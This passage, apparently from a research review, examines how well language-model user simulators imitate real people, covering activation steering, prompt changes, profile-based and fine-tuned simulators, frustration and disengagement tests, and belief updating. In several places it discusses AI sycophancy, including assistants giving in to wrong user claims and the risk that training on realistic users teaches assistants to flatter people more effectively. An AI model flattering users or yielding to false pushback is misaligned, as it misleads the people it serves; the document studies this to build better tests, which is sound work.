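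They began with 720 real conversations between people and chatbots, 30 for each of 24 types of request. For each conversation, Qwen 3.5 9B wrote a one-paragraph reflection from the user's point of view and another from the assistant's. It did this under three different wordings of the instruction, and a second model discarded reflections that did not fit the role. The researchers then recorded the activation at the first token of each reflection and averaged the differences:

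v_ℓ = (1 / |D|) Σ_d [ h_ℓ(d, user) − h_ℓ(d, assistant) ]

Here *D* is the set of conversations, and h_ℓ(d, user) is the activation at layer ℓ when the model starts to reflect on conversation *d* as the user. Both reflections are about the same conversation, so subtracting one activation from the other largely removes the topic and leaves the difference in role. The result, v_ℓ, is the user role vector.

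To steer the model, Jeong and colleagues added the vector back to the activations while the model was writing:

h′ = h + α ‖h‖ v_ℓ / ‖v_ℓ‖

The constant α sets the strength of the push. At α = 0.3, the push is 30% as long as the activation. A negative α pushes towards the assistant.

The vector captures the model's representation of a user, which may not be very accurate. In one published example, the simulated user responds to a sample message congratulating a graduate by reflecting on how well it balances pride in the past with excitement for the future. Few people who had just asked a chatbot for a greeting would write that.

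The geometry nevertheless fits the assistant-bias explanation. Jeong and colleagues extracted directions for 20 traits typical of assistants and measured the cosine similarity (−1 for opposite directions, 1 for identical ones) between each direction and the user role vector. Most similarities were negative, with "accommodating", "rational" and "cooperative" the most negative, but they were modest. A few traits, including "patient" and "deferential", had positive similarities. Pushing a simulator towards the user role might therefore make it sound more human without making it readier to disagree, which would be a problem for research on sycophancy. The study also did not compare these results with a base model, so it can't show that post-training created the opposition between the two roles.

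Steering clearly changes style. When its goal was to assemble flat-pack furniture, the unsteered model asked for help reviewing the manual, organising the parts and working through each step securely. When steered towards the user, it said it needed help with some flat-pack furniture and asked for guidance. Thirty people rated such requests for brevity, informality and how few details they revealed at once. The average rating rose from 2.23 out of 5 without steering to 3.77 at α = 0.3. Part of this change is less impressive because the steered model increasingly repeated the wording of its goal. The share of its message that overlapped with the goal was about 30% at α = 0.1 and 63% at α = 0.3.

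Simulated users' behaviour was harder to correct. Jeong and colleagues used the maths-tutoring task that Dou and colleagues had given to people, and counted how often real and simulated students showed four behaviours typical of struggling students.

| Share of the student's messages with | People | Unsteered simulator | Steered, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| A misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
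| A mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| A clarifying question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

Jeong and colleagues report that steering exaggerated the instructed behaviour by an average of 17.9 percentage points relative to people. This appears to be the mean excess of the last column over the human one. By the same calculation, the unsteered simulator is already about 7 points over, so steering accounts for only about 11 of the 17.9 points. The effect also varied by behaviour. The unsteered student almost never misunderstood anything, and steering nearly fixed that, but it also made the student far too doubtful and error-prone and barely changed its excess of questions. The average absolute gap from people was about 16 points without steering and 19 with it.

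Steering with a single vector also pulls every simulated user towards the same generic user. Jeong and colleagues put a profile of a particular student in the prompt, then had a model rank four conversations, one for each steering strength, by how clearly they expressed the profile. The model ranked the most strongly steered conversation last 38% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Steering may therefore improve the average style of a simulated population while making simulated users match specific individuals less well.

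Jeong and colleagues also used the vector to measure how far an unsteered simulator's activations pointed in the user's direction at each turn of 95 conversations, which they based on real ones of 20 to 40 messages. This user-role activation declined over the conversation under all four prompts. The decline was steepest when the prompt described the user's demographics, even though that prompt gave the highest average activation. In the maths-tutoring conversations, activation correlated at 0.52 with how closely a simulated student's writing resembled the real student's, but at only 0.20 with how closely their conduct matched. The decline is therefore reasonable evidence that the simulator's style will drift back towards an assistant's in a long session, but weaker evidence that its decisions will.

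### Instructions to be less agreeable

Most researchers can't steer a commercial model's activations, but they can change its prompt. Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini, acting as the simulated user, to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back, and show frustration after errors. They based these instructions on the differences they had found between people and simulated customers, and tried the prompt on 50 τ-bench tasks.

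| | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Words used in the first two turns | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Turns containing a dash | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Turns expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns changing strategy | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |

The simulated customer became less polite and front-loaded less, as intended. But it expressed twice as much uncertainty as people did, and it showed less emotion than before despite the instruction to be frustrated. Overall, the User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

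Most of the fall comes from the score for reactions to errors, which dropped from 73.6 to 50.1, and the calibration error, which grew from 0.18 to 0.29. The drop in the reaction score may partly be noise. If each of the 50 conversations had about ten user turns, the decline in emotion amounts to about three messages out of 500. Because the index compares ratios, that alone cuts the emotion score from 100 to 70. Zhou and colleagues call the trial a small initial experiment and do not conclude that prompting can't work. The trial does show that a prompt can fix the behaviours a researcher has in mind while disturbing others.

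### Profiles of real users

A general instruction such as "show frustration" doesn't specify how a user would show it. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) replaced such instructions with profiles of 7,275 people whose conversations appear in WildChat, a large public collection of chats with OpenAI's models. GPT-4o wrote up to 15 commands from each person's conversations, pairing each command, where possible, with the person's own words. One command tells the simulator to use "hmm" or "ahh" to indicate hesitation, and then quotes messages in which the person did so. The quotations indicate how much the simulator should do this. Each profile also includes a demographic summary.

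Zhu and colleagues tested the profiles on 600 real conversations. GPT-4o pursued each person's goal once with the profile and once without it. GPT-4o also judged whether the simulated user matched the real one on five dimensions. The overall match rate rose from 24.2% to 45.3%. This understates the improvement in behaviour, because technical knowledge, one of the five dimensions, matched 93% of the time with or without a profile. On the other four, which covered temperament, writing style, information sharing and pacing, the average match rate rose from about 7% to 33%.

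Zhu and colleagues do not report how often two real conversations by the same person would match, so it isn't clear how far 33% is from the best possible score. Some profiles also contained information about the test itself. The researchers removed quotations from the conversation the simulator had to reproduce, but they kept the commands, and in 150 of the 600 cases the commands came entirely from that conversation. A researcher simulating a person in a new situation doesn't have this advantage.

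The same study shows the effect of cruder instructions. Many τ-bench tasks tell the simulated customer how to feel as well as what to buy or cancel. When told to be extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions such as "*sobbing*", while GPT-4o just said that it was really upset. Zhu and colleagues call this overacting "directive amplification", and its size depends heavily on the model. GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with the emotional instructions and 514 without them, and its rate of frustrated language was 16.7% with them and 2.1% without. GPT-4o's rate barely changed, from 0.9% to 1.2%.

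GPT-5-mini is also the model that became less emotional under Zhou and colleagues' prompt. The two studies used different instructions and counted different words, but the contrast suggests that researchers can't assume a model told to be frustrated will show the intended amount of frustration, or even become more frustrated at all. This is a serious problem for tests of sycophancy. An assistant may well give in to a simulator that sobs and hold firm with one that remarks that it is upset, and the difference would be weak evidence of how the assistant treats real people.

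Overacting also affected task success. When Zhu and colleagues removed the emotional instructions from the retail tasks, the assistant's average success rate across six simulators rose from 61.4% to 68.4%. Adding a randomly chosen real person's profile lowered it again, to 64.9%. In the airline tasks, the profiles lowered the success rate from 48.3% to 45.1%. Individual changes ranged from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 7.3, both with the same simulator but in different domains. There were only 50 airline tasks, so a difference of three points is less than two tasks.

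In one failed task, a simulated customer with a terse profile didn't say which reservations to cancel, and the assistant cancelled four instead of two. In another, the customer was supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling, but with a hesitant person's profile, the simulator agreed to cancel at the first attempt. The profile's writing style had overridden the decision specified in the task. Real hesitant people may do this too, but this profile came from someone who had never faced that decision, so the result doesn't show what they would have done.

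### Training on real messages

Fine-tuning removes the need to describe human behaviour in a prompt. To make UserLM, Naous and colleagues took about 344,000 conversations from WildChat and had GPT-4o summarise what each user was trying to achieve, leaving out the details. They then trained the base version of Llama 3 8B to write the user's side. In the notation introduced earlier, training raises the probability

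π_u( y_t | I_u, H_{t−1} )

of each message y_t that the person actually sent, given the summary I_u and the conversation so far. An additional example at the end of every conversation teaches the model when to stop. Nothing in this procedure rewards the simulator for being pleasant or for completing the task.

UserLM kept to its role much better than prompted models. In the two tests described above, it supplied the answer in 6% of cases and accepted the change of topic in 5%, compared with 61% and 29% for GPT-4o. Naous and colleagues also ran opening messages through Pangram, a detector of AI-generated text. The average probability that the writer was human was 90% for real users, 80% for UserLM and between 0% and 3% for the prompted models, even though the prompted models had been instructed not to be verbose and to make occasional typos.

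A more realistic user also seems harder to serve. When GPT-4o was the assistant on a set of mathematics and programming tasks, it scored 74.6% with GPT-4o as the user and 57.4% with UserLM. Naous and colleagues see the lower score as a better estimate of real performance, but they had no human participants on these tasks to confirm it. Some of the drop may have occurred because UserLM conveyed only about 76% of the information in its instructions, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and was far more likely to invent demands, such as a name for the function or a ban on certain commands. People also leave out information and add demands, but perhaps not this often.

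The two large comparisons of simulated users with real people gave conflicting results for UserLM. Its feedback came closest to real users' in realsim, but it scored 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, well below GPT-4o's 71.2.

One explanation is that realsim favours UserLM, since one of realsim's two sources of real conversations is WildChat. Another is that UserLM never learned to follow instructions as detailed as τ-bench's. Its training summaries were short and general, whereas τ-bench instructions are full of names, order details and conditional preferences. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' suspicion that UserLM had trouble with task instructions. UserLM also sometimes switched roles and introduced itself as a customer service agent.

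The measures also assess different behaviors. On the index, almost all of UserLM's deficit relative to GPT-4o comes from two components. It scored 50.8 against 84.4 for how it gave out information, and 56.8 against 74.6 for clarification. But it scored higher for reactions to errors, with 80.0 against 72.4. This is roughly consistent with realsim, because complaints and changes of approach are forms of feedback. UserLM seems to react to an assistant somewhat as people do, but it is unreliable on complicated tasks. It could be the better choice, despite its lower index, for a sycophancy test in which the user has a simple aim and the reactions matter most.

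### Twenty-four simulators and their mixtures

Mehri and colleagues provide a third comparison, which also tests whether overlapping data explains UserLM's success. They sampled 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, extracted each user's goal, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals with a single assistant. A language model then described how the user in each real or simulated conversation made requests, responded, gave background and expressed themselves, as well as the purpose of each message, such as informing, asking or agreeing.

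The researchers converted the descriptions to lists of numbers and sorted them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. To check that the clusters were meaningful, they showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. The participants picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

Let P(c) be the share of real conversations in cluster *c*, Q(c) the share of simulated ones, and M(c) the average of the two. The distance between people and a simulator is then the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

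JS = ½ Σ_c P(c) log [ P(c) / M(c) ] + ½ Σ_c Q(c) log [ Q(c) / M(c) ]

It is zero if both sets of users are spread over the clusters in the same proportions. It rises if the simulator leaves out things people do or adds things they don't.

| | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| People against other people | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 0.247 | 0.531 |
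| UserLM | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.297 | 0.545 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro mixed with GPT-5.4 | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro mixed with UserLM | 0.251 | 0.401 |
| Gemma 4 31B mixed with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.346 | 0.572 |

Every simulator was many times further from people than one group of people was from another. Some of that distance may come from the difference in assistants, because the real users talked to older OpenAI models while the simulated users talked to Qwen3.5. But that difference can hardly explain the large gaps among the simulators, which all talked to Qwen3.5.

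UserLM was the closest to people on writing, but Mehri and colleagues warn that it was trained on WildChat. They give no such warning about HumanLM-opinion, another small model trained to imitate users. It equalled the best commercial models on coding, yet its User-Sim Index of 46.9 was the lowest of all 31 simulators in Zhou and colleagues' study. A simulator can therefore do well on open-ended chats and badly on τ-bench without any known overlap between its training data and those chats, so the difference in tasks and measures is the more important part of the explanation.

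Mehri and colleagues also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, simulating users on coding tasks, reproduced requests for alternatives and rejections of proposed solutions fairly well. But it missed the terse, businesslike users who simply give orders, and it invented friendly ones who open with a greeting and thank the assistant warmly. This is the pattern to expect from assistant bias, and it persists in one of the two most realistic general models in the study.

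Mixing simulators is an easy way to add variety. If half of real users are curt and half are chatty, a simulator that is always curt misses half of the population, and so does one that is always chatty. Choosing between the two at random for each conversation would match the population exactly. In theory, an even mixture of two simulators is never further from real users than the two are on average, but it is closer than the better one only if the other adds behavior that the better one lacks.

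The results fit this logic. A mixture of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did better than either model alone in both kinds of task, while a mixture of Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5, which behave alike, did worse than Gemma alone. The gains are small. On coding, the best mixture closed only about 9% of the gap between the best single simulator and the human baseline. A mixture can't include a kind of user that none of its models plays, and 30% of the comparisons between simulators found them nearly alike. In a study of long collaborations, researchers would also have to assign each simulated person to one model for all sessions, so that the person's manner doesn't change from one session to the next.

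### Assistants trained with different users

Similarity to people matters only if it makes a simulator more useful, and *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) measured usefulness more directly. The researchers trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which judge models scored each conversation, and varied only the simulated user each copy practised with. One simulator was a 14-billion-parameter model role-playing a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on WildChat users. The fine-tuned simulator started from a post-trained model, so further training can evidently reduce assistant bias.

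Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each participant saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, chose the better one and continued from there for at least five turns. The assistant trained with the role-played simulator won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained original (95% confidence interval 46.5% to 54.9%), so participants detected no improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the original and 57.3% with the one trained with the role-played simulator, and both confidence intervals were entirely above 50%.

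A developer would not have noticed the failure during training. The judge models' score for the first assistant rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with its own role-played simulator. Its rival scored 88.7 with the same simulator, so the two would have seemed equally good. With the fine-tuned simulator as the user, the first assistant scored 72.9 and its rival 82.5, which matches how people ranked them. The booking system that learned from the bigram model in 2005 had the same weakness.

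This is good evidence that realistic simulated users make better training partners, at least for a small writing assistant, but it isn't evidence that they make an assistant less sycophantic. Participants chose the replies they liked, and people may like being flattered. If so, training with realistic users could teach an assistant to flatter real people more effectively.

Suh and colleagues also tried to improve the role-played simulator by giving it varied personas, such as an impatient user, and by using larger and newer models. They tested the resulting assistants on difficult WildChat requests, with judge models checking each reply against a list of criteria. The original assistant met 51.1% of the criteria. Training it with the basic role-played simulator raised this to 53.6%, and adding the personas raised it to 57.7%. Training with the fine-tuned simulator raised it to 61.5%, though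 that simulator may have had an advantage because its own training data also came from WildChat. A larger simulator helped only if it was fine-tuned. The assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator of 32 billion parameters beat the one trained with the 14-billion version in 56.8% of comparisons, while larger and newer role-played simulators brought no significant gain. A larger model can imitate people more closely when it is trained on their messages, but if it has been trained as an assistant, it may only become a better assistant.

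## Pushback, frustration and giving up

Assistant bias distorts a test most when the assistant makes a mistake, because real users then object, lose patience or stop. They respond in five main ways. A correction identifies what is wrong or supplies what the assistant missed. A complaint expresses dissatisfaction without explaining how to fix the problem. A repeated request gives the original instruction again, often in different words, without mentioning the error. A silent workaround is a fix attempted outside the conversation, such as editing the draft by hand or trying another chatbot. Leaving means ending the conversation before reaching the goal.

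Users who refuse by working around a system or leaving send no message, so chat logs record these refusals poorly. Designers of conversational systems have still long treated them as evidence of dissatisfaction. *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020) lists abandonment and interruption as signs of dissatisfaction, alongside frustrated language and rephrased requests.

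### How often people push back

Explicit feedback is rare. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 38,992 conversations containing feedback out of 1.02 million with ChatGPT, or just under 4%. Many of the 1.02 million had only one user message, so the user had no chance to comment on the reply. *WildFeedback* (2024), the work it cites, found feedback in 12.8% of 148,715 conversations with more than one turn. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. Users give feedback through rating buttons even less often. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that users of a chat tool for software developers clicked thumbs up or down on 0.6% of turns.

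The rate is far higher among people who use coding agents, assistants that write and run code themselves. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users pushed back in 45.7% of turns by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. They also interrupted the agent mid-task in 4.5% of turns.

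The task probably explains part of the difference, since broken code fails more visibly than a weak paragraph. The definition explains another part, because Baumann and colleagues count any redirection as a correction, even when the user only adds a missing detail. A language model assigned the labels, and the logs omit sessions in which the user abandoned the agent's work entirely. So there is no single human rate of pushback for a simulator to match, because the rate depends on the task and on what the researcher counts.

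When people do react, they often ask again. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found that repeating or rephrasing a request and asking for missing detail were the most frequent feedback in 300 conversations labelled by hand. Similarly, when Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 chatbot users, eight described prompting again. Six said they would accept a flawed reply and fix it themselves, five would restart the conversation, and four would switch to another model. Some had a limit, such as two basic mistakes or 15 to 20 minutes without success. The five participants with little experience of complex tasks were especially likely to give up, and some did not know that they could tell the chatbot it was wrong. The interview counts show which reactions are familiar to people, but not how often each one occurs.

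Baumann and colleagues could directly measure how often developers worked around an agent by discarding its code, because their data link each session to the code that the developer finally saved. Developers discarded about 30% of the lines that agents had written. Some of that code may have been fine but no longer needed. A simulated user that only sends messages can't discard code, so it must either object to bad code or accept it.

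Giving up is harder to count than pushback or frustration. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used a language model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations. The model labeled 63% of them as containing some kind of failure, and in 79% of those failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In conversations with more than one user message, the share of failures with no overt sign was 50%, which is a fairer figure because those users stayed long enough to object. The most common pattern was the "walkaway", where the conversation ends abruptly. But satisfied users also leave without comment, and the researchers checked the labels mainly by comparing one model's labels with another's.

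Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the original prompts to newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The high share of invisible failures means little, because each of these conversations had only one user message, so the user had no chance to object to the new reply.

Users criticize the assistant more in long conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that negative feedback was frequent in later turns and positive feedback was rare throughout. The simulated users that praised the assistant in nearly every conversation are therefore probably least realistic late in a session, when the assistant has the most errors to defend or concede.

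### Meeting a bad assistant

A simulator could match these average rates and still push back at the wrong times. In *ConvApparel* (2026), Meshi, Balog and colleagues at Google tested for this by changing the assistant and measuring whether simulated users changed their behaviour as people did. They had 897 paid participants shop for clothes with an assistant, which produced 4,146 conversations. The system randomly sent about 80% of the tasks to a good assistant and the rest to a deliberately bad one, which misread keywords, dwelt on irrelevant trivia and searched the catalogue using incomplete information. After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and rated how they had felt at every turn.

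People reported more frustration with the bad agent than with the good one (an average of 0.16 versus 0.06) and less satisfaction (0.23 versus 0.38), but they were not furious. A simulator that produced furious responses to every poor recommendation would be as unrealistic as one that never expressed frustration.

Meshi and colleagues built three simulators from Google's Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, the second also received the three most similar human conversations as examples at each turn, and the third was fine-tuned on human conversations. For the main test, they gave the second and third simulators only human conversations with the good agent, then had them shop with the bad one. They call this counterfactual validation because the simulators have to predict how users would react to an assistant unlike the one in their data.

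This is a stronger test than checking for likeness. Let *F* be the average frustration of a group of users. A likeness test with the good agent asks whether

F_sim(good) ≈ F_people(good)

while the counterfactual test asks whether

F_sim(bad) − F_sim(good) ≈ F_people(bad) − F_people(good)

The difference on the right was 0.10 for the participants. A simulator whose frustration stayed at 0.06 whatever the assistant did would pass the first test perfectly and fail the second. It would also be useless for comparing assistants, because it would show the same frustration with a good one as with a bad one. Researchers nearly always use simulators on assistants that did not produce the training data, so the second test is closer to how simulators are used.

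The prompted simulator had instructions to quit if it became too annoyed, but Meshi and Goldman (2026), in a shorter account of *ConvApparel*, report that it stayed unnaturally polite and patient with the bad agent. The other two simulators became more frustrated, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, as people did. The simulator that used examples also adapted to the good agent when its examples came from bad conversations. There were too few bad conversations to run the same test with fine-tuning.

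All three simulators failed the likeness test. A classifier gave their conversations an average probability of 0.004 of involving a real person. Much of the difference was in vocabulary, since even a classifier that used only single words and word pairs was right 92% of the time. A simulator can therefore react in roughly the right direction while sounding artificial. For testing sycophancy, such a simulator is better than one that sounds natural but whose temper never changes.

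The weak point is how frustration was measured. Simulated users have no private feelings to report, so a judge model rated their frustration from the text. When the same judge rated the human conversations, its scores correlated at only 0.17 with the shoppers' own reports. People who read the transcripts did no better, at 0.12, although they agreed fairly well with the judge (0.49). The results therefore show that the simulators' frustration looks right to an observer, but not whether simulated shoppers reproduce the annoyance that real shoppers often felt without showing it. The human participants may also have been more patient than ordinary users, because Google paid them and warned them that the prototype might perform poorly.

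Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, applied similar logic to individual objections. They took 89 recorded coding sessions in which the user had objected to something, and replayed each session with two new agents. One agent had instructions to repeat the offending action and the other to avoid it. If a simulator objects for the same reasons as the person, the careful agent should need fewer messages from it. The score for each replay was

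s × (n_real + 1) / (n_sim + 1)

where *s* is the share of the user's goals that the agent met, and n_real and n_sim are the numbers of messages that the real and simulated users sent after the opening request.

With the team's own simulator, which tracks what the user wanted and under what conditions they asked for it, the careful agent won 66.3% of comparisons. With three other simulators it won between 50.6% and 55.6%, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. One of the three worked from a script of the user's recorded messages. Its replies scored 51.3 out of 100 for similarity to the real ones, close to the best simulator's 53.2. But when an agent departed from the recorded session, no line in the script fitted, and the simulator mostly approved the work or told the agent to continue. In 96.1% of its replays, it let the agent carry on at least once where the real user had stepped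 in.

Even the best of these simulators treats the recorded user's silence as approval, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, so it misses any dissatisfaction the user didn't voice. For the same reason, it never objects to kinds of mistakes that the recorded agent didn't make.

### Knowing when to leave

Jeong and colleagues also tested whether models can predict when a person would leave, and whether steering with the user role vector helps. They selected 735 real ChatGPT conversations of eight turns each, covering eight kinds of disengagement. After each assistant reply, a model predicted whether the user would continue or disengage. The first prediction of disengagement counted as the model's answer and was correct only if it came at the eighth turn.

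The second and third columns of the table give the reported results. The last two, calculated from them, show how likely each model was to predict leaving at any one turn, given that it had not already predicted it.

| | Left too early | Left at the right turn | Chance of leaving at each earlier turn | Chance of leaving at the last turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 48.4% | 4.4% | 9.0% | 8.5% |
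| Steered, α = 0.1 | 52.2% | 5.4% | 10.0% | 11.3% |
| Steered, α = 0.2 | 55.8% | 5.9% | 11.0% | 13.3% |
| Steered, α = 0.3 | 66.8% | 4.4% | 14.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.0% | 3.9% | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.4% | 10.7% | 12.1% | 26.4% |

Simulated users left at the same turn as the real person 3.9% to 10.7% of the time. Leaving at random, with a one-in-eight chance at each turn, would match 4.9% of the time. Unsteered Qwen was no more likely to leave at the turn when the person actually left than at any earlier turn. Only Gemini 3 Flash clearly responded to something in the conversation that preceded a real departure.

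Steering made Qwen leave more often but hardly improved its timing. At the strongest setting, it predicted that about 15% of users would leave after the first reply. A higher quitting rate alone doesn't show that steering has fixed the simulated users' excessive patience. If they leave at almost random moments, a careless assistant loses only slightly more of them than a careful one does.

Every person in the test stayed for eight turns, so the sample excludes the least patient users, and a model that predicts early departures will score lower than it would on a full range of conversations. The test also measures only prediction. A model that correctly predicts when a person will leave might still continue the conversation when it plays the user, because its prompt gives it a task to finish.

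### Simulators built to be difficult

Researchers can also make simulated users uncooperative on purpose. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) simulates four behaviours chosen from research on difficult customers and logs of chatbot use. It tests five assistants on τ-bench and on MultiWOZ, a set of travel and restaurant booking tasks. The falls in this table are relative to the same assistant's success with a cooperative simulated user, averaged over the assistants and both benchmarks.

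| Behaviour | Example | Average fall in success |
|---|---|---|
| Going off on tangents | Asks for sightseeing advice while booking a train | 29% |
| Sending incomplete messages | "Book train, 2" | 18% |
| Requesting things beyond the agent's powers | Wants a window seat when the booking tool can't reserve one | 12% |
| Becoming impatient | Abuses, threatens or hurries the agent | 11% |

A separate module produces each behaviour. The impatience module, for instance, can activate when the assistant admits a failure, or when the user has supplied all the necessary information and still has no result. Each activation makes an outburst more likely, and after the first outburst the user stays cynical. All five assistants apologised far more to impatient users. Each task allowed only 30 steps, so the apologies used up steps the assistants needed for the work.

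Prompting a model to be difficult had much less effect than using the modules. When the simulated user was both tangential and incomplete on MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded 87.6% of the time with a prompt alone and 76.1% with the modules. Nine people compared the two versions and preferred the modular one about 70% of the time. The modular simulator is therefore more convincing than the prompted one, but the study did not compare its behaviour with that of real customers on the same tasks.

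An obvious objection is that these simulators provide a stress test and not a sample of users. Someone chose how often the simulated customers would misbehave, and the choice was extreme. According to their slides, Shim and colleagues added a tangent to every message the user sent. Hardly any real customer does that. The success rate with a real population would be

Σ_k w_k s_k

where w_k is the share of users of type *k* and s_k is the assistant's success with them. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded on 45.5% of τ-bench tasks with cooperative users and 39.5% with tangential ones. If one customer in ten were tangential, its overall success rate would be 44.9%, a barely noticeable drop. The study supplies values of s_k for extreme users but no values of w_k, and the rates of pushback in real logs vary too much between settings to fill the gap.

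The objection rules out reading the 29% as a forecast, but it matters less if the aim is to find or fix weaknesses. When Shim and colleagues trained a small model only on cooperative conversations, it succeeded with 61.2% of users who made impossible requests. Adding uncooperative conversations to the training raised that to 85.7%. Difficult users also didn't change the ranking of the five assistants for any of the four behaviours on either benchmark. However, the assistants' scores were mostly far apart to begin with, so the ranking might have changed if they had been closer.

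These simulated users are also cooperative in that they never give up. One module makes sure that the user eventually provides every detail of the task, and another stops the conversation from ending too soon. The researchers then reran any conversation in which some of the information was still missing. These measures ensure that each failure is the assistant's fault, but they exclude users who answer two questions, lose patience and leave. The impatient simulated user is still useful for testing sycophancy, because it can get angry when the assistant correctly says that something is impossible. Polite simulated users seldom put that kind of pressure on a correct answer.

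### One error, three transcripts

Suppose someone at a food bank is writing its annual report with an assistant. At turn 6, the assistant writes that visits rose by 40%, but the spreadsheet shows a rise from 5,000 to 6,000, which is 20%.

A user may notice a wrong figure in the assistant's work, close the chat, correct the figure by hand and finish the report alone. The transcript then ends with a fluent paragraph from the assistant and no objection from the user. An evaluator who checks the spreadsheet can find the error, but can't tell whether the user left because they noticed it, were satisfied or were interrupted. A judge model that doesn't check the arithmetic may record a success. Because the user never disputed the figure, the transcript can't be used to test whether the assistant gives in under pressure.

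A second person replies, "No, it's 20%," and the assistant apologises and changes the figure. The evaluator knows that the user noticed the error and that the assistant accepted a valid correction, but a sycophantic assistant would also have changed the figure. To tell the difference, the evaluator needs a matching case in which the assistant wrote 20% and the user wrongly insisted on 40%. The evaluator can also check the rest of the report. If an earlier paragraph used the 40% rise to justify hiring two more staff, an assistant that understood the correction would revisit that paragraph too.

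A role-played simulator politely asks the assistant to rewrite the paragraph to match the figures in the spreadsheet. The assistant recalculates and writes 20%. The transcript shows that the assistant can recover when a user stays and points it to the right data, but not how many people would have done so.

The effect on the totals can be large. If 100 people encountered this error, and 50 left, 30 corrected it and 20 asked again, an assistant that recovers whenever the user says anything would complete 50 reports with people and 100 with the simulator. An evaluator who studied only the human conversations containing a correction would find that the assistant recovered in all 30, and might decide that the error was harmless. Those 30 are also the only human conversations in which the user disputes what the assistant wrote, and the simulator never does so.

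## Changing one's mind

A user can give way to an assistant's argument in different ways. Suppose the organiser of a village fete plans to hold it in a field in April, and the assistant argues that it will probably rain. The organiser may come to think rain more likely, which is a change of belief. They may ask for a plan that uses the village hall instead, which is a change of requirement. Or they may write "you're right" to end the discussion and book the field anyway, which is only verbal agreement. Each can happen without the others. For example, if the field's owner withdrew permission, the organiser would move to the hall without changing their opinion of the weather.

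A transcript directly shows when a user agrees verbally, and it shows a changed requirement when the user asks for something different. It shows what the user believes only if somebody asks. When a simulated user says "you're right", that may only be a likely next sentence. The simulator also has nothing to do outside the conversation that would reveal its belief, so the researcher has to ask for its opinion separately or give it a later decision to make.

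*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu et al., 2025) measured public statements and private opinions in the same discussions. It put 2,788 Americans into groups of four. Each person privately rated a controversial statement on a six-point scale, wrote three public posts, chatted with each of the other members in turn, and then rated the statement again. Language models later took the participants' places, starting from their real opinions. People's views converged slightly, with the standard deviation within a group falling by an average of 0.10 for private ratings and 0.08 for public posts. When Llama 3.1 8B played every participant, it fell by 0.34 and 0.18. One participant distrusted the mainstream news throughout, but the simulated counterpart said it had changed its mind and moved from 1 to 6. Fine-tuning on other groups' discussions kept the counterpart at 1 and reduced the average fall for private ratings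 to 0.06.

The simulators' public posts therefore understated how far their private ratings had moved. *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch in groups of models, which often adopted a false claim in their private answers without endorsing it in the discussion. So neither a simulator's agreement nor its silence reliably shows whether its view has changed. *To Manipulate or Not* (2026) records a model's reported opinion separately from whether it accepts, rejects or ignores each argument. A private answer is still only generated text, and it is useful to the extent that it predicts what the simulated user does next.

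### Three comments and a five-point scale

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) is the most controlled comparison of people and models. It surveyed 391 people in the UK on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, participants rated a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), read three comments from a Reddit forum, rated the statement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six models then simulated each participant, using a prompt with the same comments and the person's demographics, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and true initial rating.

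| Model | Average human rating minus simulated rating | Average size of the error | Agreement on ranking the comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 | −0.02 |
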